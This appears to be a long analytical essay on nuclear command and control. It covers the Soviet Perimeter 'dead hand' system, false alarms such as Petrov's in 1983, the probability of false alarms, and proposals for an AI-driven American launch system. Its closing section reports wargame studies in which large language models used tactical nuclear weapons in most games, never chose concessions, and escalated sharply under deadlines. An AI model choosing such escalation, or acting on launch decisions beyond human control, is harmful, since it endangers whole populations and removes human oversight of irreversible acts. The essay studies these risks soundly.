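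Keeping Perimeter secret also increased the danger of a rash attack. George Shultz, the American secretary of state when Perimeter went on duty, was never told of it. American planners who believed that killing the Soviet leadership would paralyse its missiles had more reason to consider trying, and if Soviet leaders suspected such plans, they might feel more pressure to launch quickly. The United States kept a command post in the air around the clock for much the same purpose as Perimeter but, as Thompson pointed out, told the Soviets about it.

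### What the insiders said about its purpose

Thompson's article appeared 24 years after Perimeter entered service, and people who worked on a doomsday system may well come to prefer an account in which it prevented a war. Earlier testimony mostly gives a different purpose. Blair wrote in his 1993 article that the Soviets devised the scheme to stop a sudden strike from paralysing their arsenal. David Hoffman, whose book *The Dead Hand* came out in 2009, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear decapitation in the late 1970s, as NATO prepared to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. That fear arose too late to explain why development began in 1974, but it may explain why the work continued.

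Korobushin had been responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces. He raised Dead Hand in December 1992, when his interviewer asked about Presidential Directive 59, an American policy that, according to press accounts at the time, suggested targeting the Soviet leadership early in a war. He replied that the directive would have been futile because the system would launch every remaining missile even if all the leaders and command centres were gone. In the record that Hines and colleagues printed, he does not mention the system calming anybody. This omission is only weak evidence against a calming effect, because the record consists of notes on a conversation of about an hour and includes no question about restraint.

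Nobody has published a Soviet document that gives restraint as Perimeter's purpose. Belyakov's 1985 paper, the closest thing to one, points to deterrence instead. BDM's analysts argued that written records rarely explain why a decision was made, so the lack of such a document does not rule out restraint.

The Soviet system may not have had a single purpose. The engineers may have wanted to build it, while the officers wanted a way to retaliate if a strike killed the leadership. Burr and Savranskaya report BDM's finding that the defence industry used its influence to build weapons that the armed forces had not asked for. Surikov's account fits this pattern, since the director of his institute and the party secretary in charge of military industry had both approved the automatic trigger that Marshal Akhromeyev rejected.

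The best support for Thompson's claim is the automatic variant that the Soviet Union never deployed. A leader could have cancelled it after a false warning, so whoever proposed it must have been thinking about false alarms. Some people who worked on Perimeter probably saw restraint as an advantage, but it was probably not the main reason for building the system.

### Whether it changed anything

Even if Perimeter was not designed to restrain Soviet leaders, it could have done so, but only if they might otherwise have launched too early. The evidence on whether they might have is mixed. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet prime minister until 1980, opposed even launch on warning and, according to Soviet witnesses whom Burr and Savranskaya cite, forbade his colleagues to discuss it. Brezhnev renounced pre-emption in 1980. Marshal Akhromeyev told the BDM interviewers that nuclear use had to be avoided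 if at all possible and that a decision to pre-empt would take so long that the country would be left with only a responsive strike.

Korobushin, however, said his main objective had been a system that could launch as soon as it detected American launches, and he believed he and his colleagues had achieved it. By his account, satellites would detect the missiles about 30 minutes before impact, and radar would confirm their course about 14 minutes before the first one landed. An order took 13 seconds to reach every launch site, and the Soviet missiles could be ready in 60 seconds. If the leaders deliberated for ten minutes after the radar confirmation, they would have less than three minutes to spare.

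Perimeter did not replace this plan. Blair reported in 1993, more than eight years after the system went on duty, that Russia still kept thousands of strategic warheads poised for immediate launch. A government that trusted its backup could have relaxed that posture. Moscow may have kept the option of immediate launch without intending to use it on weak evidence, but anyone arguing that Perimeter calmed the Soviet command has to explain why the command stayed so ready to fire.

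Perimeter would have helped most against the Pershing II. In January 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, told the West German politician Hans-Jochen Vogel that these missiles could reach Soviet territory in close to six minutes, compared with thirty for missiles from America (National Security Archive, 2018). Korobushin's timetable required more than six minutes. Vitaly Katayev, the party's former arms adviser, who joined in Korobushin's interview, said that the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles and could only have been aimed at the leaders in Moscow. Such an attack would have left plenty of weapons but nobody to order their use, and Perimeter addressed that problem.

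Andropov was also the leader who most needed calming. As head of the KGB in 1981, he had made it Soviet intelligence's main objective "not to miss" Western preparations for a nuclear strike. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving ambassador in Washington, recalled that only Andropov, among the general secretaries he had served, probably believed that an attack could come unexpectedly at any moment. But Andropov died in February 1984, eleven months before Perimeter entered service. Mikhail Gorbachev, who did not expect to need the system, took power two months after it entered service and was the Soviet leader for most of the time it operated under the USSR.

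None of these witnesses describes a leader waiting because Perimeter existed. The system was not yet on duty during the best-known Soviet false alarm, in September 1983. The claim that it restrained leaders therefore rests on reasoning about how they would decide, not on a recorded case.

Assurance might also have made leaders bolder. By the late 1960s, according to Burr and Savranskaya, Soviet officials reasoned this way about the other side, holding that American leaders must never feel secure enough to "exercise their will in Europe with impunity". Suppose the illustrative risk of 1 in 1,000 a year comes from one crisis a decade, each with a 1 in 100 chance of a rash launch, and Perimeter cuts that chance to 1 in 500. The yearly risk would fall from 10 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. If the leaders' new confidence tripled the number of crises, the risk would instead be 6 in 10,000, and half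 of the reduction would be lost.

There is no sign that Perimeter led Soviet leaders to take more risks, and it would be surprising if it had. It guaranteed retaliation but did not protect Soviet cities. The General Staff concluded in 1981 that any use of nuclear weapons would be catastrophic, and a leader who accepted that had little reason to be less cautious just because his death would be avenged.

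### Calm by other means

Schelling's preferred remedy for haste was a force that could survive an attack, such as missiles in submarines. To compare such a force with Perimeter, we can split s into the chance that enough weapons survive and the chance that an order reaches them. The figures below are again illustrative, with C equal to R.

| Arrangement | Weapons survive | Order gets through | s | Threshold p* |
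|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable silos and ordinary links | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Submarines added | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Perimeter added | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Submarines and Perimeter added | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Submarines alone do little for a leader who fears decapitation, because their crews would be waiting for an order that nobody was alive to give. If he had only Perimeter, he would still worry that an attack could destroy his silos. The Soviet Union worked on both problems. Blair mentions deep command posts in the Urals with hardened antennas for ordering submerged submarines to strike.

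The Soviet Union could not rely on submarines as heavily as Schelling might have wished. Burr and Savranskaya note that Soviet planners kept building heavy land-based missiles, which Washington considered destabilising, because they were cheaper and because the country's geography made submarines hard to deploy. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that the submarines most likely to join a pre-emptive strike were those tied up at the pier. A submarine in port is an easy target, so its owner has one more reason to fire early.

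Predelegation would fix the command problem without any sensors. If submarine commanders carry sealed instructions, as British ones do, no order has to reach them after the capital is destroyed. A commander hidden at sea also has far more time to find out what has happened than Barrett's officer, who has an hour. But giving such authority too early or to too many people is dangerous. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that states which let lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis risk unintended escalation, even if neither side crosses an established red line. Perimeter avoids the worst of this problem because its officers receive their authority only after explosions and a loss of contact. Sealed instructions avoid it too, provided that crews can tell whether the government has been destroyed or their radio has failed.

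Another possibility is to let the leader order a delayed response. An essay on American nuclear command published by the Carnegie Endowment (2019) proposes giving the president this option, which it calls "decide under attack". As with Perimeter in Thompson's account, the aim is to reduce the risk that a president under intense time pressure fails to answer a real attack or answers a false one. The option would require weapons and communications that survive the first strike, and these would cost more than a few command rockets. A country that could afford them would have the same reason to wait, without relying on a system that could mistake a terrorist's bomb for an American attack.

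## False alarms in nuclear early warning

Waiting helps a leader only if some warnings are false, and many Soviet warnings were. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, pieced together the known cases from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, because almost no documents about them are available. He is fairly confident that the most serious ones are now known. It is harder to establish how close any of them came to causing a launch.

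### How a warning reached the leadership

The Soviet Union watched for American missiles from space and from the ground. Its first warning satellites, called Oko ("eye"), carried a telescope with a mirror about 50 centimetres across and infrared sensors that detected burning rocket motors. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) explains that the satellites could detect a motor against the background of space but not against the Earth's surface. They therefore had to view the American missile fields at a shallow angle, close to the edge of the Earth's disc. They sent their images in real time to Serpukhov-15, a control station about 70 kilometres southwest of Moscow, where a computer searched the data for launches and operators could also watch the images.

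The radars detected missiles later than the satellites did, once the missiles had risen above the horizon, but measured their course more accurately. The radars also did not rely on infrared light, so an optical effect that caused a false reading in a satellite's sensor would not affect them.

The Soviet Union's early-warning satellite system, Oko, was unreliable from the start. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. The early satellites also carried a pre-committed automatic response, a self-destruct charge triggered solely by losing contact with ground control. These charges had destroyed 11 of 31 satellites by 1983, when engineers stopped installing them.

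Serpukhov-15 reported to the command post of the early-warning army, which reported to the General Staff through the Air Defence Forces. Some alarms apparently went up this chain automatically, and each post then added its own assessment. If the General Staff accepted a warning, its duty officer would set up a secure conference call that probably had to include the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. They could then use portable terminals called Cheget, the Russian "nuclear suitcases", to issue the preliminary command that readied the forces for a launch order.

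According to Podvig, the General Staff would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before anyone ordered a launch. Even then, the leaders could have chosen not to respond.

### September 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at Serpukhov-15 shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Soviet relations with the West were very bad. Three and a half weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) mentions the coming deployment of Pershing II missiles in Europe and preparations for a NATO exercise.

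Oko's computer registered a missile launch from the United States and four more within minutes, enough to trigger a "missile attack" warning. The alarm went automatically to the early-warning army and apparently to the General Staff. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the satellite's picture did not show the launches. Petrov told the army command post that he judged the alarm false.

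He later explained that he thought an attack out of the blue was unlikely even in that tense autumn, and that a real one would not have begun with a handful of missiles. He also knew that the system was new and had given false alarms before. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was the deputy head of the department that wrote Oko's combat algorithms and spent most of his time fine-tuning its software, so few officers would have been better placed to doubt it. By contrast, *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) warns that people who rely on an AI system without knowing how it reaches its conclusions could not be certain its assessment was correct.

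Ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. A commission that reported to the defence minister found that Oko's software had mishandled reflected sunlight. According to a semi-official history, the minister then had a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer.

In *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022), Podvig admires what Petrov did but disputes the popular story that he stood alone between a computer error and nuclear war. *The Man Who Saved the World*, published by NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, is more careful than most versions, but it still suggests that his decision may have prevented an all-out war. Podvig points out that Petrov could not launch anything and could not have hidden the alarm, because it had already gone up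 the chain of command. At least three higher levels could have rejected it. If all of them had believed it, the most drastic step Soviet procedure allowed was the preliminary command. As far as Podvig knows, Petrov never claimed to have saved the world.

This correction depends on whether the Soviet Union would have launched on warning. Blair (2014) wrote that the Soviets followed the United States into an "accident-prone policy" of firing on indications from satellites and radars. Podvig replies that Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. The country had no radars far beyond its borders, so its leaders would have had very little time to decide, and satellites did not add much. Planners also expected enough missiles to survive an attack to retaliate. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive,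 but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

Podvig accepts that the Soviet forces were technically able to launch on warning, and Korobushin's timetable shows that some officers worked hard to make this possible. The two positions differ on whether the leaders would have done it. There is no sign that the General Staff considered acting on the alarm in 1983, but so few records are available that this is weak evidence that it did not. If Petrov had not rejected the alarm, somebody else probably would have, but that person would have known less about Oko and would have been advising Andropov, who was unusually ready to believe in a surprise attack.

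### Training data, a mistaken order and a research rocket

On 13 January 1978 a senior party official visited an early-warning radar in the Soviet Far East. To show him how it worked, the unit's commander ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data simulated a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In March 1979 operators were using the track of an American missile for calibration, and the system treated the track as real. Nobody started the procedure for a retaliatory launch in either case.

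In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces an automatic order to go on combat alert, but only one missile division obeyed it.

Khodorkovsky describes this order as a preliminary instruction to prepare missiles for launch, which makes it sound like the preliminary command that unlocks the forces. Podvig notes that Yarynich, whose book describes the incident, used the term in a different sense. The order raised the alert level, as the General Staff might do in any crisis, but did not make a launch possible. The incident is still useful evidence of how people behave, because most of the officers disobeyed the order even though they were trained to obey such orders. Such scepticism prevents accidents, but commanders who rely on it cannot be sure that their officers will obey a genuine order.

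The best-known Russian alarm after the Cold War came on 25 January 1995, when scientists launched a rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. The rocket, a Black Brant XII, was much larger than any previously launched from Andøya. It flew towards the North Pole and climbed to about 1,500 kilometres, within view of the early-warning radar at Olenegorsk on the Kola peninsula. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators.

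The next day, President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his Cheget terminal during the incident to talk to his military leaders. The story has persisted, for example in an item in NTI's collection called "When Yeltsin Reached for the Nuclear Briefcase". Podvig doubts Yeltsin's account. No well-informed source without an interest in the matter has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals on the day of the incident, and some evidence suggests that aides demonstrated the device to Yeltsin a day later. No account describes him issuing the preliminary command.

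American systems failed in similar ways. In October 1960 a radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising Moon, and its computers misidentified them as a Soviet attack. Officers were sceptical partly because Khrushchev was in New York. In November 1979 a simulated attack appeared on live screens at the air defence command in Colorado. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations and found that none had detected a launch. Twice in June 1980, a faulty computer chip inserted false missile counts into warning messages, and bomber crews started their engines.

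### How much an alarm proves

Most alarms are false because attacks are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a real attack comes on one day in a million. A sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over a million days it would produce about 1,000 false alarms and 0.99 true ones, so the chance that any given alarm is real is

0.99 / (0.99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.1 percent.

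Petrov's reasons match the terms of this calculation. He already thought an attack was unlikely, and he knew that false alarms happened. He also thought a real attack would begin with many more missiles. If only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with so few, while false alarms usually show only a few, the chance that his alarm was real falls to roughly 1 in 100,000.

A second sensor helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first's. Two sensors of this quality would both give a false alarm on one day in a million and both detect a real attack on about 0.98 days in a million, so a double alarm would be real about half the time.

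The improvement quickly disappears if the sensors have even a few false alarms in common. For example, a fault in a computer that processes data from both sensors could cause both to give a false alarm. The table's first column gives the share of each sensor's false alarms that come from a cause affecting both.

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | False double alarms | Chance that a double alarm is real |
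|---|---|---|
| None | One in about 2,700 years | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | One in about 1,400 years | 33% |
| 1 in 100 | One in about 250 years | 8% |
| 1 in 10 | One in about 27 years | 1% |
| All | One in about 2.7 years | 0.1% |

Counting by days understates the reliability of independent sensors, because two alarms several hours apart would not confirm each other. If the alarms must come within ten minutes of each other, chance coincidences become about 70 times rarer, and a double alarm from independent sensors is real about 99 percent of the time. The stricter rule barely helps with sensors that share one false alarm in ten, because a common cause sets off both at the same moment. The chance that their double alarm is real stays at about 1 percent.

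Several of the historical errors arose where data from different sensors was combined, or at a later stage. In November 1979 the false attack came from the American command's computer, so more satellites would not have helped. Officers found the error by asking the sensor stations directly. The Soviet chain of command had a related weakness. Four command posts that received the same signal from Oko were relying on one sensor. Each could contribute judgement, as Petrov did, but their agreement did not mean that four sensors had detected an attack.

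A fault that sets off both sensors is most dangerous when the leader already fears an attack. If he thinks the chance of an attack on a particular day is 1 in 1,000, alarms from two sensors that share one in ten of their false alarms would raise his estimate to 91 percent. If his fear is mistaken and the true chance that day is still one in a million, the correct estimate after both alarms is 1 percent.

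### The incidents and Perimeter's conditions

Perimeter went on duty in 1985, so of the Soviet and Russian incidents described here, only the Norwegian rocket could have involved it. Its conditions are the leader's advance permission, explosions on the country's territory, and lost contact with the leadership and General Staff. We can see how well these conditions exclude errors by supposing that Perimeter had been in service during all the incidents.

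| Incident | Source of the error | How far it went | Perimeter conditions known to have been met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | Automatic alert order sent by a fault | About thirty command centres; one division obeyed | None |
| January 1978 | Training data showing a Chinese attack | General Staff | None |
| March 1979 | Calibration track treated as real | No launch procedure started | None |
| September 1983 | Sunlight misread by Oko's software | Apparently the General Staff | None |
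| January 1995 | Norwegian research rocket | A command centre in Moscow; Yeltsin's involvement disputed | None |

The American alarms would have failed the same test. They caused no explosions, and the leadership did not lose contact with its forces.

Only the first condition depends on early warning. Had Soviet leaders believed the 1983 alarm, they might have issued the preliminary command, and Podvig notes that the threshold for doing so is "not prohibitively high" because the command launches nothing. A false alarm would then have switched Perimeter on. But the system would still have needed signs of a nuclear explosion, which are ground shaking, raised radiation levels and a pressure wave, and sunlight on clouds produces none of these. The officers in the bunker would also still have been able to reach Moscow.

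Early-warning sensors detect signs that an attack may be coming, but many harmless events can mimic those signs. Perimeter's sensors detect the effects of warheads that have already exploded, which are much harder to mimic. However, the country has to absorb the first explosions before anyone can be sure it is under attack.

An accidental nuclear detonation is one error that could still get through. Two missiles exploded in their silos in 1967, according to Podvig. In September 1977 a crew on Kamchatka damaged a missile's fuel tanks while loading it onto a submarine. The missile caught fire and exploded, and its nuclear warhead landed in the water undamaged. None of these accidents caused a nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion on Kamchatka, thousands of kilometres from Moscow, would probably not have cut the links to the leadership. Barrett's scenario is the dangerous case because a single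 explosion in the capital satisfies both remaining conditions.

A limited strike is harder to deal with. Gennady Khromov, whom Podvig interviewed about the history of Soviet strategic forces, indicated that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated for a single missile or even a single detonation, which they could have put down to an accident. But they could have held back only if they survived and could communicate. If one warhead killed them or cut them off, the officers in the bunker might see much the same indications as after an attack by hundreds, and would have very little information to tell the two apart.

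Communications can also fail for reasons unrelated to a nuclear attack, such as sabotage, overloaded networks or conventional bombing. Such a failure would meet the third condition, and in a crisis the leader might already have met the first. A launch would then depend only on the explosion sensors and the officers.

Those sensors report to a console, which could have the same weakness as the radar in the Far East. If someone ran the console in training mode without telling anyone, it might show the crew both explosions and lost contact, because a realistic exercise would include both. The conditions would then no longer be independent. The main safeguard would be that the forces cannot carry out a launch order until the real leadership has actually issued the preliminary command. No published record describes such an error at Perimeter's command post, but the 1978 incident also stayed out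 of public view for many years.

### Russian early warning in 2026

Russia's official doctrine now gives early warning more weight than Soviet procedure did. The 2020 version allows nuclear use after "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or its allies. A 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles and other weapons, and does not explicitly require the attack to be nuclear. Podvig thinks the wording clearly allows launch on warning, but that it may be there mainly to make an attacker less certain. He expects the basic procedure to be much the same as the Soviet one, because the reasons for preferring to wait have not changed.

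Part of this data would come from Russia's early-warning satellites. The *Blog archive* of Podvig's website records that Russia had lost all of these satellites by February 2015. It launched the first of a new type, called Tundra, that November. Hendrickx's *EKS* describes how Soyuz rockets carry Tundra satellites from Plesetsk in northern Russia into the same kind of elongated orbit that Oko satellites used. Unlike Oko, they can apparently detect a missile against the Earth's surface, so they do not have to look at a shallow angle past the edge of the planet.

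Russia has launched six Tundra satellites, and analysts disagree about how many still work. *Space segment of Russia's early-warning system* (2025) reported three working in March 2025, down from four in January 2024, and said their coverage might not be very reliable. In December, *The space segment of the Russian early-warning system* (2025) reported that perhaps only one still worked, because most of the satellites no longer seemed to be making their usual orbit corrections.

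Podvig partly withdrew that conclusion within days. In *Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet* (2026), he reported objections from two satellite watchers, Jonathan McDowell and Scott Tilley. The four newest satellites had kept roughly to their stations, then began to drift west together around September 2025, which looked more like a planned manoeuvre than four failures. Tilley had also picked up radio signals consistent with normal operation. Podvig found this fairly convincing but still thought the missing corrections were a bad sign. His site's status page, *Early warning*, lists four satellites that may be working as of January 2026. Four should be enough to watch all likely launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably require the full constellation of ten.

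The radars are in better condition. The same page lists eleven modern Voronezh radars as operational, along with several older ones. The main doubt concerns Olenegorsk, where the Norwegian rocket set off the alarm in 1995. *Russian early-warning radar network in 2026* (2026), an August update, could not establish whether the replacement radar there had entered service or whether the old one was still running.

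In 2002 Podvig thought the decline of Russian early warning was very unlikely to make a mistaken launch more probable, because early warning had such a limited role in the command system. His argument is weaker if the new doctrine reflects a real change in procedure. If the satellites failed, the "reliable data" would have to come from radars alone, so the leadership would be warned later and would have no second kind of sensor to check the warning.

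## Automated nuclear launch and the loss of human control

A government that expects less warning can prepare to ride out an attack, or it can try to respond faster. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued for a faster response. They thought the United States might need an artificial intelligence system that would detect an attack, select a response and order it without waiting for the president.

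### The proposal for an American dead hand

The United States would have at most half an hour's warning of a ballistic missile attack, and Lowther and McGiffin expected newer weapons to shorten that time. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at about five times the speed of sound, might strike six minutes after launch, and stealthy cruise missiles might destroy command posts before anyone detected the missiles.

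In "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin suggested an AI launch system because the time available to respond to a nuclear attack was shrinking. The president would decide in advance which response should follow which attack, and software would detect the attack and order the response. They also considered three other remedies. The United States could build forces that survive a surprise attack, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways, but many Americans would die in the first strike and the leadership might die with them. It could strike first when intelligence showed an attack coming, which they called "antithetical to American values". Or it could station its own fast missiles near Russia and China to frighten them into negotiating arms control, which would fail if either refused. They conceded that AI's failures were "numerous", and said that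 the shrinking time worried them more than the choice of remedy.

About five years later, their War on the Rocks article *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* described the procedure. A newly elected president would go through a range of attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster than the present one and show the president the response chosen earlier that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the incoming weapons to the nearest scenario and authorise the chosen response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch from manual to automatic and tell the adversary about the switch.

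Manual mode addresses a real weakness, which is that a president would have less than ten minutes to decide and, according to the article, does not take part in the exercises that rehearse the decision. Choosing responses in peacetime resembles Ulysses giving his orders before he hears the Sirens' song, and in manual mode the president could still depart from the chosen responses.

Automatic mode is much harder to defend. Lowther and McGiffin say an American dead hand would serve a similar purpose to Perimeter, but Perimeter requires nuclear explosions and a loss of contact, whereas the American system would launch on warning without a human decision. That would remove the delay that Perimeter may have made possible. In 1979 and 1983, warning systems falsely reported the kind of event that would trigger the American system.

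As a safeguard, several algorithms of different design would assess the same data, and a person would step in if they disagreed. This would catch a flaw in one algorithm but not bad data that led them all to the same wrong result. Lowther and McGiffin also point to the current practice of checking infrared satellites against radar. Yet they want the system partly because of cruise missiles that radar can miss. Requiring both kinds of sensor to agree might make the system miss the attack it was built to detect, while relying on either one alone would make false alarms more likely. If the president were called in when the algorithms disagreed, he would have the same few minutes as before.

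*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) disputes the claim that new Russian weapons have shortened warning time. Avangard, a hypersonic glide vehicle, is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile over a long flight, so it gives leaders more time. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, can threaten ports but not an air base in Nebraska. Submarines off the coast could hit Washington with cruise missiles, but they could also do that during the Cold War. O'Brien thought Russia had built the new weapons mainly to get past missile defences.

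He makes a good case that the danger is old, but it can still be serious. He proposes mobile command posts, backup links, sealed letters like Britain's, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight. These would give the president more time or make his death less useful to an enemy, without leaving the decision to software.

O'Brien also doubted that a computer could cope with the information available in a war. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned AlphaGo Zero, which mastered the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, but had admitted that nobody can practise nuclear war that way. O'Brien added that the positions of the pieces in Go are always known, whereas in a war the enemy would feed false data to the sensors and then attack them. A system that treated missing data as a sign of attack could start a war, and one that ignored it could miss a real attack.

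He would rather use software to help people understand a crisis earlier. In 1962 American intelligence photographed a Soviet ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts connected the photographs only in January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. Software that had connected them in time could have warned Kennedy that warheads had probably reached Cuba, while leaving him to decide what to do.

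### Automatic threats as a tool of coercion

Lowther and McGiffin wanted to deter an attack on the United States. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked whether automatic launch could also help an aggressor. They ran three survey experiments in Britain and registered their hypotheses in advance.

In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia is still under Vladimir Putin and has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version he keeps control of the launch, while in the other he announces that Russia's AI systems will launch automatically if its early-warning sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm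 that he has given the order, and in the automatic version they also confirm that the system is on.

In the first experiment, Schwartz and Horowitz explicitly told respondents that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. They worried that this wording exaggerated the contrast, so they removed it from the two later experiments. The table shows the effect of making the threat automatic.

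| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Estimated chance of a Russian launch if NATO intervened | 12.3 points higher | Higher | About 39% for both versions |
| Support for intervening | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
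| Perceived risk of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, 20 percent of those who read the automatic version strongly opposed intervening, compared with 10.9 percent of the others. Even so, between 42 and 47 percent supported intervening, depending on the version.

The public's answers fit Schelling's view that a threat is more believable when the leader cannot back down, but the MPs' answers do not. The MPs became less willing to intervene even though they did not think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, or may have thought an automatic system would make it easier to explain to voters why they backed down. Both are plausible, but the experiment did not test either. With 117 MPs, nine points is a net shift of about ten people.

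Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that fear of an accident might encourage a target to back down. But the survey defined an accident as a launch that happens even though NATO has not crossed the line, so staying out of Estonia would not prevent one while the system was on. A calculating government should care about how much intervention adds to the risk. In the first experiment, the estimated chance of a launch after intervention and the perceived risk of an accident rose by nearly the same amount, so the added risk hardly changed. Respondents still became more cautious, perhaps because they assumed that Russia would switch the system off once NATO gave way, or because they found the situation more frightening.

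A survey cannot reproduce the pressure on a cabinet in a real crisis, and few MPs are nuclear experts. The larger problem is that the scenario told respondents the system was on, whereas a real government would have to guess. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) acknowledge in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a later article for a wider audience, that a state is unlikely to show anyone its source code and could claim to have such a system without taking the risk of building one. The claims about an automatic mode in Russia's Perimeter show how hard it is for outsiders to check such claims. But Schwartz and Horowitz think a threat might work even if the target only suspects that the system exists, especially if the state making the threat is losing a war and seems desperate.

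A device that binds its owner can therefore be used to coerce others as well as to restrain the owner, depending largely on what triggers it. Russia could not use Perimeter to seize Estonia, because its launch conditions include nuclear explosions on Russian soil. If the trigger were instead NATO aircraft over Tallinn, the system would protect a Russian conquest. However, a radar operator or computer that mistook a training flight for an attack could then cause a launch that the Russian leader did not want.

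### How people lose control

People lose control most plainly when they build a sequence that nobody can stop, such as Kahn's doomsday machine. In practice, they may be able to stop a sequence but act too late. Automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, in which, as Schwartz and Horowitz note, shares lost hundreds of billions of dollars in value within minutes. The market recovered from those losses, but the damage from a missile strike on a city would be irreversible.

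Making the override easier to use could also make it easier for an enemy to forge the stop signal and disable the automatic launch just before attacking. Designers therefore have a reason to protect the override with codes and checks, but any of these can fail when the real leader needs to stop a launch.

People can also lose control when a person must still approve every launch, because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for this bias in an experiment published in 2024, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were not officers and their answers had no real consequences,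 but the pattern suggests that a short training course could make an officer more prone to automation bias than no training would.

Making a launch system more accurate can make a mistaken launch more likely if officers come to rely on the system. Suppose, for illustration, that a system wrongly recommends a launch once in 100 years and its officers reject nine out of ten wrong recommendations. A mistaken launch then happens about once in 1,000 years. Engineers improve the system so that it errs only once in 200 years, but the officers come to rely on it and now reject only half of its errors. A mistaken launch then happens about once in 400 years, two and a half times as often as before.

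Petrov knew Oko well enough to doubt its warning, but an officer who sees only the machine's conclusion has little basis for doubting it.

Finally, a leader may switch the system on in a panic. Lowther and McGiffin would have presidents choose their responses calmly in peacetime, but would let them move to automatic mode in the middle of a crisis. Switching the system on may also feel like a small step, because it kills nobody at the time and can seem to avoid a harder decision. If the aim is to protect a country from a frightened leader, the switch needs as much protection as the launch order, perhaps a waiting period or a second person's consent. Either would make the system less useful as a quick response to a surprise attack.

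### Would a machine be less rash?

A machine might seem a safer judge than a frightened president because it does not get tired, drunk or angry. Researchers have begun to test this idea with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models played 18 games against one another, and each also played one game against a copy of itself. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Each side then announced what it intended to do and chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew.

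At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. An all-out nuclear attack occurred three times in the tournament. Gemini chose one deliberately, and the accident rule escalated lesser choices by GPT-5.2 into the other two. No model ever chose any of the eight available actions that involved some concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its violence only a quarter of the time.

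The most relevant result for a launch system is that GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with deadlines. It was so restrained in games without them that it lost every match against the other models. When the scenario set a time limit, it won 75 percent of its games, and its median peak on Payne's escalation scale, which runs up to 1,000, rose from 175 to 900. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he cannot fully isolate the deadlines' effect. But the case for an American dead hand is that future crises will be hurried, and anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without time limits would have judged it safe.

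Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found far less nuclear use in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models standalone multiple-choice questions, including 76 escalation scenarios. They varied the country and wording and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers across four areas of nuclear policy. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its escalation answers, although the models chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

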